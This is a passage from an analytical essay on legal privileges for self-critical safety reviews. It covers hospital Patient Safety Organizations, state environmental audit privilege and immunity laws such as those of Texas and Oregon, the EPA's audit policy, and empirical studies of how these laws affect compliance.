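The HHS inspector general reported in *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges* (2019) that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said feedback from the PSO had helped prevent future events. Uncertainty about the legal protections was one of the programme's main difficulties.

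These answers show that hospitals like the service, but they are weak evidence that patients are safer. The hospitals had chosen to join and were judging their own decision. They also received advice and comparisons with other hospitals along with the privilege, so their satisfaction does not show how much the privilege contributed.

The inspector general's studies of patient harm provide a harder test, because reviewers identified harm from medical records and then checked whether the hospital knew about it. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The newest study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that hospitals still missed about half of harm events among patients discharged in October 2018.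 They investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements.

The second figure is much better than the first, and PSOs became common between the two periods. But hospitals also adopted electronic records and other ways of detecting harm in those years. The studies did not compare hospitals that used PSOs with similar hospitals that did not, so they cannot show whether the Act caused the improvement.

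In both studies, staff often failed to report an event because they did not think it needed reporting. A privilege can ease a nurse's fear of a lawsuit, but it won't lead her to report a drug reaction she considers an ordinary complication. Clearer definitions and routine searches of medical records would address that problem more directly. The small number of investigations is more troubling for supporters of the Act, because the Act gives root cause analyses its strongest protection.

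The Act also required HHS to create a national network of databases that would accept reports without identifying details, analyse trends and publish the results. The first public data appeared in 2019, 14 years after the Act passed. Providers and PSOs choose whether to contribute, so the data show what kinds of events they submit but not how common those events are.

AHRQ, the agency that handles the listing of PSOs, has since lost much of its capacity. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, and layoffs followed in April. The reorganisation did not repeal the privilege, and the Act gives the power to list PSOs to the health secretary, who can assign the work to another office. But some office still has to process the certifications that PSOs must renew every three years. If a PSO's listing lapsed, it would no longer meet the Act's definition,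 and a hospital that sent it a new root cause analysis could not rely on the reporting route to claim the privilege.

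## State environmental audit privilege and immunity laws

Under the Patient Safety Act, a hospital can keep a root cause analysis privileged even if it ignores every recommendation in it. State environmental audit laws usually set stricter conditions. A company can lose the privilege if it finds a violation and does not promptly start correcting it. In many states, a company that promptly starts correcting the violation and reports it can also avoid a fine.

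An environmental audit is a company's review of its own compliance with pollution law. Auditors walk the site, take samples, interview staff and compare the plant's operations with what its permits allow. The public can already see much of what a plant emits, because permits require companies to measure and report it. Auditors look for problems missing from those reports, such as an unlisted drain or a missed test.

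An audit may uncover a violation that is expensive because fines accumulate by the day. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's main environmental regulator, can impose up to $25,000 a day for most violations and, since September 2023, up to $40,000 a day for some, according to its *Annual Enforcement Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). At $25,000 a day, a tank that leaked for 200 days could cost its owner $5 million. Many environmental crimes also require proof that the offender acted knowingly, and a manager who has read an audit report about the leak can't claim ignorance. Neighbours could also use the report in a damages suit.

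Most fines are much smaller than the maximum. TCEQ issued 1,170 administrative orders in fiscal 2025, with penalties totaling about $8.4 million, or roughly $7,200 per order. But 18 court judgments that year totaled $65.9 million. Before an audit, a company can't know whether the worst violation it finds would lead to an administrative order or a court judgment.

### The spread of the laws

Oregon enacted the first environmental audit privilege on July 22, 1993. Colorado followed in 1994 and added immunity from penalties. Early in 1997, *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws* (Grayson and Riewer 1997) listed 19 states with audit statutes. Eleven of these combined a privilege with some relief from civil penalties, seven had only a privilege, and South Dakota had only penalty relief. California and Vermont had adopted agency policies instead.

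In *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges*, a 1997–98 study of the statutes' wording, Stensvaag also found a privilege in Alaska. Stoner and Miller (1999) reported in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* that more than 20 states had some kind of audit law by about 1998 and another 11 had policies. Congress considered two bills for a federal privilege in 1995 but passed neither.

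These totals don't show how many states have the laws now, because legislatures gave several of the laws expiry dates. Idaho's was due to lapse at the end of 1997 and Colorado's in June 1999. Texas kept its law and moved it into the state's health and safety code in 2017.

### What the privilege covers

Oregon's law and the current Texas law show the two main designs.

| | Oregon (as of 1997) | Texas (current law) |
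|---|---|---|
| Where the privilege applies | Civil and administrative cases, and criminal cases with more exceptions | Civil and administrative cases only |
| Label on the report | Required | Recommended, but a missing label does not forfeit protection |
| What defeats the privilege | Fraud, failure to correct violations promptly, or a prosecutor's compelling need for evidence unavailable elsewhere | Fraud or failure to correct violations promptly |
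| Immunity from penalties | None | From civil and administrative penalties, on conditions |

The *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017), part of the state's Health and Safety Code, defines an "audit report" as all the documents and communications that a voluntary audit produces. These can include interviews, photographs, laboratory results, legal analysis and a plan for repairs, as long as the company gathered the supporting material mainly for the audit. The privilege so defined covers some raw facts as well as opinions.

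The privilege does not cover information that a regulator requires the company to collect, keep or report, information that a regulator gets from its own observations or sampling, or information that anyone learns from a source outside the audit. An auditor who saw a leak may testify about it, but nobody can force the auditor to testify about the privileged parts of the report.

Stensvaag points out that regulators could destroy the privilege by requiring companies to keep more information. Texas forbids its agencies to adopt rules that circumvent its audit privilege act, but it cannot stop the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from demanding more records.

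A company that claims the privilege must first show that it applies. The opponent can ask a judge to review the report in private (in camera), but must prove that an exception applies, usually without having seen the report. The judge can release the part of the report that shows a violation if the company did not promptly start correcting the violation or did not keep working on it. A company that knowingly claims the privilege for excluded information risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is a weak deterrent if the information could prove a $5 million violation.

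The duty to correct violations addresses a problem from the heater example, where a simple privilege made it cheaper for the company to ignore a weak spring. Under the Texas rule, the company would lose its privilege when it most needed it if it ignored the spring. But the rule applies only to violations of environmental, health or safety law. If an audit finds that a tank is dangerously thin but still legal, the owner can leave it unrepaired and keep the report privileged.

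### One leaking tank in Texas

Suppose a Texas chemical company decides to audit a plant where it stores solvent.

1. In February the company sends TCEQ a notice that names the plant, the scope of the audit and the start date, March 1. The notice is a public document. If the company posts it after the audit begins, it may lose the immunity.
2. The audit begins. The company has six months to finish it unless TCEQ grants an extension.
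3. On April 10 a contractor finds solvent dripping from a corroded valve into the soil, and gaps in an inspection log that regulations require the plant to keep. The contractor's photographs, soil tests and recommendations are privileged. The log is not.
4. The company promptly discloses the violations to TCEQ by certified mail. It must do so before TCEQ opens an investigation or detects the violations itself.
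5. The company replaces the valve, removes the contaminated soil within a reasonable time and cooperates with any investigation.
6. TCEQ checks that the company has corrected the violations and imposes no civil or administrative penalty. The plant's compliance history lists the violations as voluntarily disclosed.

The fourth step can be hard to time. According to Mondaq's *Preparing for a Wave of Citizen Suits in Texas*, an article of legal advice, only confirmed violations qualify for immunity. The company may therefore need more soil tests before it writes to TCEQ, but it must also disclose promptly.

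The company needs to give notice and disclose only if it wants immunity. It could skip both, repair the valve and still claim the privilege if a neighbour sued. The neighbour could sample the soil next door but could not get the contractor's results. Immunity does not protect the company from that suit. TCEQ could also still order a clean-up, because the Act does not treat remedial orders as penalties.

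The immunity would not apply if solvent had reached the neighbour's well and caused substantial harm, or if the leak had created an imminent and substantial risk of serious injury at the plant. Grayson and Riewer object to a similar exclusion in the EPA's own policy, arguing that serious violations most need investigation and prompt disclosure. The Texas privilege partly addresses this objection because it can still protect the report on a serious leak if the company starts repairs promptly.

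The company would also lose the immunity if it had caused the leak knowingly. The exceptions for repeat offenders and economic gain are narrow. The first applies only if the same plant has had several significant violations from separate events within three years and the company has not tried to bring the plant into compliance. The second applies only if the violation gave the company a substantial benefit and "a clear advantage over its business competitors". A company that saved $200,000 by neglecting its valves could probably keep the money if its competitors were much larger or had neglected theirs.

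TCEQ's *Guide to the Audit Privilege Act* explains that Texas extended the law in 2013 to prospective buyers, who may inherit problems they had no chance to prevent, such as a leaking tank. They can audit a plant before the purchase without giving notice, then disclose what they found within 45 days of closing. They must certify that they were not responsible for the plant's compliance and did not share a controlling owner with the seller.

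### How often Texas companies use the law

By September 1996, about 16 months after the Texas law took effect, companies had carried out 289 audits under it. They had sought immunity 44 times, and the state had refused it once. Nobody had claimed the privilege. Grayson and Riewer, who give these figures, also report little or no use of the Illinois and Mississippi laws.

Use in Texas later grew, though unevenly. The state's fiscal year ends in August.

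| Fiscal year | Notices of audit |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,271 |
| 2014 | 1,256 |
| 2015 | 966 |
| 2016 | 2,724 |
| 2017 | 2,142 |
| 2018 | 1,330 |

Companies sent another 994 notices in the first half of fiscal 2019. TCEQ's report for fiscal 2025 attributes about 80% of a rise in notices in 2022 to the oil and gas industry, particularly in the Permian Basin. Notices rose again in 2024 because two companies each listed more than 500 sites. Disclosures of violations increased in 2023 and 2025, the year after each rise in notices.

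A few large companies can thus change the totals, which makes the number of notices a poor measure of how many firms the law has persuaded to audit. The delayed rise in disclosures is more informative, because it shows that the audits were finding violations and that companies were telling the state about them. It does not show how many of those companies would have audited and made repairs anyway. (Later research compared auditing in states with and without these laws.)

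### The fight over delegated programmes

The federal government relies on states to carry out much of its pollution law. Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a state can issue permits and punish violators in the EPA's place, but only if the EPA finds that the state has adequate power to enforce federal requirements. A state whose law exempts certain violators from fines may not qualify.

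The EPA opposed the state laws and offered its own policy, which reduced penalties but created no privilege. It argued that nobody had shown a need for a privilege, and that one would encourage secrecy and lead to lawsuits over what it covered. Steven Herman, the EPA's head of enforcement, told state officials in September 1996 that federal statutes set "a bottom line below which no state can go".

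The agency could enforce this view by withholding approval. In June 1996 it gave Michigan and Idaho only interim approval to run the Clean Air Act's main permit programme, and told both to change their audit laws before receiving full approval. It also questioned whether Texas could still run that programme and the federal programmes for water pollution and underground waste injection. Environmental groups filed petitions challenging the delegation of programmes to all three states.

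Texas and Michigan amended their audit laws in 1997. According to Stoner and Miller, who both worked at the EPA, the changes met specific federal requirements for enforcement powers and public access to information. Before the amendments, Grayson and Riewer listed Texas among the states that offered relief from criminal penalties. The current Texas Act offers no such relief, and its privilege does not apply in criminal cases.

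Pressure from the EPA may also have influenced other states. Vermont's environmental agency opposed a privilege and immunity bill, and adopted a policy consistent with the EPA's about five months after the bill failed. Idaho's governor declined to support renewing the state's law in its existing form. Supporters of the state laws called the EPA's tactics "delegation blackmail", and a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives urged the agency to let the states experiment.

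The EPA had a stronger case against immunity than against the privilege. Immunity directly removes a state's power to fine a violator, a power the EPA has to check for before it approves a programme. A privilege removes some evidence, but the state can still inspect the plant, take samples and demand the records the law requires. Grayson and Riewer argue that even states with both kinds of protection kept enough power to enforce the law aggressively. That is plausible for ordinary violations, but less so for those an inspector would be unlikely to find without the audit.

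### Why the protection stops at federal law

The EPA can bring its own case even in a state approved to run a federal programme. Suppose the chemical company discloses its leak and Texas waives the fine. If the leak also broke federal law, the EPA could still seek a federal penalty, because the Texas immunity covers only sanctions that the state imposes.

The state privilege would not necessarily keep the audit report out of that case either. As in the medical cases, federal judges decide which privileges apply to federal claims, and Stensvaag writes that state audit privileges will often not apply in federal proceedings. Companies also cannot count on the self-critical analysis privilege. A federal judge in Connecticut refused to recognise it in *United States v. Dexter Corp.* (1990), a government suit under the Clean Water Act. Federal judges in Florida and Georgia protected environmental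 self-evaluations in 1994 and 1996. The Florida case was about who should pay to clean up a polluted site, and the protected reports covered past pollution.

The state laws therefore protect a company best in minor cases, which the EPA would willingly leave to the state and in which the company needs the least protection. If the violation is serious, the company has to consider how the EPA might use the same facts.

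### The arguments for and against

Industry lawyers argued that companies would not look hard for violations if opponents could use the results against them. Stoner and Miller reply that the EPA had used audits in few enforcement actions, so the fear was "based more on perception than reality". This reply is weak because a company might also worry that its neighbours would use an audit against it, and because the EPA had kept the right to ask for an audit once it had independent evidence of a violation. A better reply is that companies have other reasons to audit, including fixing problems before an inspector finds them.

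Prosecutors feared that audit privilege would block evidence of what managers knew. The title of a 1996 law-review article by Linda Spahr called it "the straw that breaks the back of criminal prosecutions". The EPA warned that defendants would claim the privilege for any evidence needed to prove a violation.

Texas has largely addressed the prosecutors' objection by excluding criminal cases from its privilege. In Oregon, a company could claim the privilege in a criminal case only if it showed that it had promptly begun to correct the violation, and a prosecutor with a compelling need could still overcome it.

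The objection remains stronger for civil enforcement. Texas inspectors may not ask for an audit report during an inspection. A regulator that uses its right under another law to review privileged information must later prove that its evidence did not come from that review. An official who wants to preserve a civil case may therefore find it safer not to read the audit.

Environmental groups and other opponents objected to the secrecy. People who live near a plant have an interest in knowing what has leaked into their soil, and the company's audit may contain the only early measurements. Supporters can reply that the privilege does not cover required monitoring data, and that the company might never have taken the audit's measurements without the privilege. As with other safety reviews, though, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company would have taken them anyway.

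Opponents of immunity argue that it lets violators escape punishment for harm they have already done. The Texas conditions are a reasonable answer, since a company must disclose and correct the violation to avoid the fine. The remaining weakness is that a company that spent nothing on maintenance for years can still end up financially better off than one that always obeyed the law, unless its gain was large enough to trigger the exception.

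### A privilege with few court decisions

Courts seem to have rarely dealt with these privileges, unlike the medical ones. Judging by the early Texas figures, one reason may be that companies used the law for its immunity and did not need to invoke the privilege. A company that discloses and repairs a violation also leaves the state with little to sue over.

A current Texas dispute shows how much remains unsettled. In January 2022 Samsung discovered that wastewater was escaping from its semiconductor plant in Austin. It reported the release and hired the consulting firm Arcadis to investigate. Arcadis produced one report on the ecological effects of the acid wastewater and another on surveys of the stream. In March Samsung gave the first report and a draft of the second to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which attached both to its own investigation report in May. In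 June a reporter asked for them under the state's public records law.

The state's attorney general decided that TCEQ had to release the reports, and a trial court agreed. In its December 2025 appeal brief, Samsung Austin Semiconductor (2025) argues that the investigation was "voluntary", as the Act requires, because no law or order obliged the company to commission the reports. According to the brief, the attorney general argues that state rules required Samsung to take reasonable action in response to the spill, and that the investigation was part of that action.

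The parties also disagree about whether Samsung gave up the privilege. A company can show an audit report to a regulator without losing protection if it claims confidentiality when it does so. Samsung relies on a standard confidentiality notice in its email and on "draft" markings on the second report. It sent a letter reasserting confidentiality only after TCEQ had finished its investigation, but nine days before the reporter's request.

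Samsung has a good textual argument on the first issue, since a general duty to respond to a spill differs from a duty to write a particular report. Courts in Kentucky and Florida have denied the Patient Safety Act's protection to hospital incident reports, but state rules in those cases specifically required hospitals to keep such reports. Samsung's harder problem may be that the audit privilege act protects assessments of compliance with the law. But the titles of Samsung's two reports suggest that they measured the wastewater's effect on a stream, which the public could reasonably want to know whether or not Samsung had broken a rule.

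Samsung filed the brief 30 years after the Texas privilege took effect, yet the brief appears to cite no earlier decision interpreting the Act. It relies instead on dictionaries, general rules for reading statutes and cases about other privileges. A company planning an audit in Texas therefore has a detailed statute to follow but few rulings on what its central terms mean.

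## The EPA's audit policy of smaller penalties and no privilege

A Texas company that discloses and repairs a leak can often avoid the state's fine and withhold its audit report from its neighbours. For violations of federal law, the EPA offers a much smaller penalty but no privilege for the report, and it publishes the resulting settlements.

The EPA wants the information in audit reports to stay available because it may explain what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent another. Under a privilege, according to EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), neither law enforcers nor injured members of the public could get it. This assumes that companies would write the reports without a privilege, the same assumption that divided Judge Corcoran and the Ninth Circuit. To encourage companies to audit without one, the EPA offers smaller penalties for violations they find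 and disclose themselves.

### From a promise to a web portal

In 1986 the EPA promised not to ask companies routinely for their audit reports. This made an audit less likely to start an investigation but did not reduce the fine for a violation that the company reported. In April 1995, as state privilege laws spread, the EPA (1995) announced an interim policy that removed the punitive part of the penalty for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their violations. Companies that met most of the policy's conditions could have that part reduced by up to 75%. The agency issued a final version that December.

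The 2000 revision gave companies 21 days to disclose a violation and clarified how the policy applies to companies with several plants or newly acquired plants. JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* notes that the policy's text still dates from 2000, although the EPA issued new guidance on it in 2021.

The EPA later made two changes without rewriting that text. In August 2008 it offered better terms to new owners who want a "clean start" at a plant with old violations. They can negotiate an audit agreement with a disclosure schedule that suits them. In 2015 the agency opened eDisclosure, an online portal that companies must now use for most civil disclosures. New owners and companies reporting possible crimes still contact the agency directly.

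### The nine conditions

A company gets the full benefit if it meets all nine conditions.

1. **Systematic discovery.** It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, meaning a documented routine for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.
2. **Voluntary discovery.** No law, permit, order or settlement required the monitoring that revealed the violation. A reading from a compulsory smokestack monitor does not count.
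3. **Prompt disclosure.** It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law requires.
4. **Independent discovery.** It disclosed the violation before an inspection or investigation began, a citizens' group gave notice of a suit, someone else complained, an employee blew the whistle or a regulator was about to find the problem.
5. **Correction.** It corrected the violation within 60 days of discovery and remedied any harm. If it needs longer, it must tell the EPA in writing before the 60 days run out.
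6. **Prevention.** It agreed in writing to take steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. **No repeats.** The same or a closely related violation has not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. **No serious harm.** The violation did not cause serious actual harm, may not have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
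9. **Cooperation.** It gave the EPA the information needed to decide whether the policy applies.

Even a careful company can fail the third condition, because the 21 days start as soon as anyone working for the company, including an outside agent, has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the Texas example, a contractor saw solvent dripping from a valve on April 10. If that was enough to suggest a violation of federal law, the company would have until May 1 to write to the EPA and until June 9 to finish the repair. Texas gives immunity only for confirmed violations, so the company might still be waiting for soil tests when the federal deadline arrived. The EPA advises companies that are in doubt to disclose anyway and let the regulator decide. If federal law required the company to report the leak immediately, the 21 days would not apply.

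### What disclosure saves

An EPA penalty usually recovers the economic benefit, which is the money the company saved or gained by breaking the law, and adds a gravity-based penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The policy removes the gravity-based penalty if a company meets all nine conditions and cuts it by 75% if it meets all of them except systematic discovery.

Suppose a factory put off buying a filter, which saved it $50,000, and the gravity-based penalty for the violation is $200,000.

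| | Gravity-based penalty | Economic benefit | Total | Disclosure pays if the chance of getting caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EPA catches the factory | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | – |
| The factory discloses and meets all nine conditions | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| The factory discloses but did not find the violation systematically | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 40% |

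The last column compares the certain payment with the expected fine for not disclosing. It leaves out lawsuits and the cost of the filter, which a factory could keep postponing if it didn't disclose.

The EPA gives two reasons for still collecting the $50,000. Taxpayers who pay late expect to owe interest, and a company that delays spending on compliance should not do better than they do. Collecting the money also protects competitors that bought their filters on time. The agency may waive this part of the penalty if the amount is insignificant. It also waives this part for new owners when the previous owner delayed the spending, according to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025). This is sensible because the new owner did not choose the delay and would otherwise have a reason not to look for violations.

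Even when the EPA recovers the economic benefit of a violation, a factory that gets the full discount ends up roughly as well off as if it had obeyed the law. It has little to lose from a first violation it expects to disclose, which is how Stafford's model could produce more self-reports without better initial compliance. The ban on repeat violations limits this problem.

### Prosecutions and audit reports

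The EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets conditions 2 to 9, acts in good faith and adopts a systematic way to prevent further violations. It makes an exception if management concealed or condoned violations, or if senior managers knowingly took part in them or deliberately ignored them. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the EPA can still recommend charges against individual employees. A plant manager deciding whether to disclose a violation may therefore face a greater risk than the company does.

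The EPA also promises not to request or use an audit report to start an investigation. This protection is much weaker than a privilege. If the agency has independent evidence of a violation, it may seek any relevant information. It may also ask for the report to check whether a company qualifies for a reduced penalty, though it says it does so only when the information is not readily available elsewhere. In a criminal case, a company that wants leniency must hand over the part of the report that revealed the violation and let investigators question the auditors.

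The policy's definition of an audit report excludes testimony about the audit and the data collected in it, but the Texas privilege can cover some of that data.

### What the policy leaves open

The policy does not bind a company's neighbours, who can sue over a leak and demand the audit report. The EPA's published settlement may alert them to the leak. Many federal environmental laws also allow citizen suits, in which private people enforce the law against a violator. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, consider the law unsettled but think that a reporting violation generally cannot support a private suit once the company has corrected and disclosed it. Illegal emissions are more likely to support such a suit.

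States can also bring their own cases. The EPA shares information about disclosures with the states that run federal programmes on its behalf, subject to its confidentiality rules. It will generally respect a state's decision to reduce a penalty if the state's policy meets federal minimum standards. But it opposes the broader state privilege and immunity laws and has pressed several states to change them. A Texas company that wants relief from both the state and the EPA must meet both sets of conditions.

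The policy also does not bind the EPA. It is guidance for settlements, creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, and allows the agency to depart from it in a given case or revise it without public notice. Some companies asked for a regulation instead, to make the results more predictable. The EPA replied that the policy was working and was easier to amend than a regulation. The FAA's waiver for pilots has a similar weakness, but at least the FAA's ban on using their reports is in a regulation.

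### "Compliance First" in 2025 and 2026

In a memo dated December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, then the acting head of EPA enforcement, told staff to make compliance the main goal of every civil case, ahead of what Fish and Walkley's *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (2026) calls "prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement". Under the memo, the agency will promote self-reporting and audits and defer to states that run approved programmes, according to Winston & Strawn's *Compliance First*. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) notes that the memo added no audit privilege and did not change the penalty policies.

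Laura Thoms, a former Justice Department environmental lawyer now at the advocacy group Earthjustice, told E&E News (*Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?*) that the memo's instruction to halt enforcement when a company raises concerns lets polluters delay their own cases. The law firm K&L Gates reads the memo's exceptions as leaving most conventional EPA cases outside the memo's informal approach, so the effect may be smaller than Thoms feared.

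Softer enforcement could also undermine the audit policy that the memo is meant to promote. The factory in the example discloses if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 20%. If it expected to settle for $125,000 instead of $250,000 when caught, that threshold would rise to 40%, even though the terms for disclosure had not changed.

The record so far is disputed. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 2,127 civil cases concluded in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credit the Biden administration and that environmental groups have found a historic downturn in enforcement under Trump. These accounts could all be right, since a case can take years to conclude. The fiscal year also ended before the memo came out.

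In February 2026 the EPA proposed that anyone planning a citizen suit under one of seven environmental laws must send the agency the required advance notice electronically, through a central office. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes "Prior Notice" Rule to Require Electronic Submission* (2026) calls this a small procedural change with potentially large strategic effects. Some environmental laws bar a citizen suit if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation, so earlier warning could give the EPA time to act first. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes New Citizen Suit Notice Requirements* (2026) connects the proposal with "Compliance First" and its aim of limiting the influence outsiders have through lawsuits. If citizen suits became rarer, companies would have less to fear from disclosing emissions, but they would also have less reason to look for them.

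### How many companies disclose, and what they disclose

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. By 2020, more than 10,000 organisations had done so, at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. In fiscal 2025 the EPA received 538 disclosures or new-owner audit agreements, covering 957 facilities. The portal received an average of about 540 disclosures a year from 2016, according to Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022), although the two figures do not cover exactly the same disclosures. Use of the policy seems steady rather than growing.

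Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted that such totals meant much. A 1998 EPA newsletter had highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities, but 511 of these were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. They compared 137 audit-policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary cases from the same years to find out whether this was typical.

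Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations in the audit-policy cases and 17% in the ordinary ones. The average proposed fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 under the audit policy, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases. The pattern remained when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, so a few huge cases like GTE's do not explain it. But many disclosures were still under review at the time, and the sample would exaggerate the share of simple paperwork cases if those settled fastest.

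The penalty arithmetic may explain much of the difference. A company that gets the full discount saves money by disclosing when the gravity-based share of the fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and disclosure spared it a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million, so it stood to gain if it had even a 3% chance of getting caught. If a factory had saved $2 million by postponing pollution equipment and faced a gravity-based penalty of $500,000, it would gain by disclosing only if its chance of getting caught was above 80%. Requiring companies to pay back what they saved protects honest competitors, but it also makes the policy least attractive for the most profitable violations.

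Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this properly because they knew the size of the economic benefit in only a few cases. They also suggest that paperwork violations may be cheaper to find and that disclosing emissions carries more risk of a private suit. They again suspect that some minor disclosures are a distraction. Other companies may find serious violations and fix them without telling anyone. That would be good for the environment, but the companies would get no penalty reduction and the EPA would not count the violations.

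The main reply is that paperwork violations can matter. Most of the disclosed violations fell under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires companies to tell local authorities about hazardous chemicals. Firefighters who do not know that a building contains tonnes of acid are in more danger than they would be from many small leaks. Pfaff and Sanchirico accept that a reporting failure can be worse than an emission, so they also compared fines. Even among EPCRA violations, the average fine under the audit policy was about half the average in ordinary administrative cases.

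The mix of violations may have broadened since then. EPCRA accounted for 72% of the violations in the 1990s sample and the Clean Air Act for 0.2%. The National Law Review gives later shares of 55.3% for EPCRA and 17% for the Clean Air Act. These figures show which law a company broke but not how, and a Clean Air Act violation can also be a failure to file a form.

Between 1995 and 2020 the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. One case involved an evacuation and another the death of an employee. The small number is reassuring for a company worried about the eighth condition, but companies with dangerous violations may not have applied.

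Pfaff and Sanchirico also worried that large numbers of minor disclosures would take up staff time. The portal automates the simplest cases to reduce this burden. If a company reports an EPCRA violation and certifies that it meets all nine conditions, it automatically receives an electronic notice of determination, as Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* explains. Everything else goes into a second category, which EPA staff are supposed to screen for crimes and imminent hazards. In June 2022, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* found that the agency could not be sure this screening worked. By Thompson Hine's account, half of the EPA's regional offices were not screening these disclosures at all, so a company's timely report of a dangerous leak could have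 gone unread at the regional office.

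## What studies found about environmental audit laws

Audit laws are easier to study than the other privileges because states adopted them at different times, mostly between 1993 and 1998, and some never did. Researchers can compare states with and without the laws over the same years. They cannot do this for the bar on NTSB reports, which has applied nationwide since 1934.

Economists estimate a law's effect by comparing the change in a state that passed it with the change in a state that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state's paint factories released 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year before it passed a privilege law and 80 tonnes a year afterwards, while releases from paint factories in a neighbouring state without a law fell from 100 tonnes to 90. The estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 10 tonnes a year, not the full 20, because releases also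 fell by 10 tonnes in the state without one.

The method works only if releases in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. They may not have, because states that pass audit laws differ from other states. A legislature friendly to industry might pass an audit law and cut the inspection budget in the same year, and researchers using this method would attribute the effects of both to the law.

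Many studies also measure recorded violations, most of which come from inspections. Suppose 20 of a state's 100 factories are breaking the law. Inspectors who visit 30 factories at random will find about six violators. If they visit only 15, they will find about three, so recorded violations will halve even though no factory has changed its behaviour.

Reported violations can rise while pollution falls. In late 2007 Ohio introduced a compulsory online system for reporting wastewater discharges, which emailed a facility within 24 hours if it reported a discharge above its limit. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) compared Ohio with Indiana, which had no such system, from 2005 to 2012. Reported violations rose in Ohio relative to Indiana, while discharges fell relative to the legal limits, though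 the fall was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

### Do the laws lead companies to audit?

The main argument for the laws is that companies will audit more if the results cannot be used against them. Two studies measured auditing directly, and neither found this effect.

According to Stoner and Miller, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed companies and concluded in 1998 that audit laws had no impact on self-auditing or disclosure. The survey relied on companies' own reports, and many of the laws were only two or three years old. But companies that wanted to keep their protection had a reason to say it mattered, so the finding of no impact is more believable than a positive finding would have been.

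Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied facilities owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. State privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on whether a company audited, so chance could plausibly explain any difference between the states. Facilities were more likely to be audited if their parent companies were large, had been inspected before, or faced a greater threat of having to pay to clean up contaminated sites.

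This sample may have been unlikely to show an effect. Large companies have a lot to lose from an undiscovered violation, so many would audit with or without a privilege, as in the heater example. The laws might still persuade smaller companies to audit, but the study did not cover them.

Better data on auditing are scarce because companies do not have to tell the EPA when they audit. Disclosures are also hard to count. Stafford found that the EPA's office for six Midwestern states listed 31 cases of self-disclosure on its website, but only seven of them appeared in the agency's national docket. Most researchers have therefore studied the laws' effects on violations or pollution rather than on auditing.

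### Hazardous waste violations

From 1992 to 2001, Stafford followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste. Stafford measured compliance by whether inspectors found at least one violation at a facility in a given year.

Inspectors do not choose facilities at random, so Stafford estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. This mattered because the unrecorded factors that made an inspection more likely also tended to make a violation more likely. The table shows the estimates for a typical facility as each policy is added to the ones above it.

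| Policies in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| The EPA's audit policy | 31% | 18% |
| Plus a state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Plus state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| Plus a state self-policing law | 22% | 12% |

In this table, a self-policing law is a state version of the EPA's policy. The audit privilege is associated with fewer inspections and violations. Adding immunity is associated with more inspections and slightly more violations, though the estimate for violations is imprecise.

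The figures for the EPA's policy are the least reliable. The policy took effect everywhere at about the same time, so no state could serve as a comparison. Stafford also did not control separately for each year, as Guerrero and Innes point out, so any national improvement in the late 1990s could look like an effect of the policy. The policy had no statistically significant direct effect on violations in most of the EPA's ten regions, but it was associated with more violations in one region and fewer in another.

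The same weakness affects the large estimate for state self-policing laws. States passed most of these laws from 1996 onwards, when the number of hazardous waste inspections was falling nationally. Part of the estimated effect may therefore reflect that national decline rather than the laws.

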